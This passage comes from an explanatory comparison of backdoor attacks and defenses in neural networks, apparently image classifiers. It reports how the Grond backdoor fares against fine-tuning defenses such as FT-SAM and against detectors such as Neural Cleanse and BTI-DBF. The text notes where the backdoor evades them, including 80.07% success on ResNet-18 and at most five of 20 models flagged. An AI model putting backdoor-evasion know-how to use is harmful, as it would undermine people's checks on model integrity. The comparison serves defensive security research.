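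| 0.5 | 82.43% | 84.30% | 99.74% |

Wu and Wang found that backdoored models made more errors than benign ones at every perturbation budget. When Xu, Liu and colleagues tested Grond, the backdoored model made fewer errors than the benign one once the noise was large. The two tests may not be equivalent, though. Xu, Liu and colleagues give only the range of the noise, and if they drew it at random, it was weaker than Wu and Wang's perturbations, which were chosen to do the most damage.

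FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model in a way that reduces unusually large weights, was the strongest defense in the comparison. It brought the success rates of ten of the twelve known attacks below 6%. The other two, Narcissus and Adap-blend, had survived both ANP and CLP, and FT-SAM reduced them to 23.98% and 22.4%. Grond evaded FT-SAM on ResNet-18, where its success rate was still 80.07%, but on DenseNet121 the defense held it to between 17% and 24%.

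Five detectors, including Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF, each flagged at most five of 20 Grond models. BAN, the detector based on adversarial neuron noise, was not one of the five detectors. Grond's designers ran all of these tests, and a group trying to defeat the attack might choose stronger defenses or better settings.
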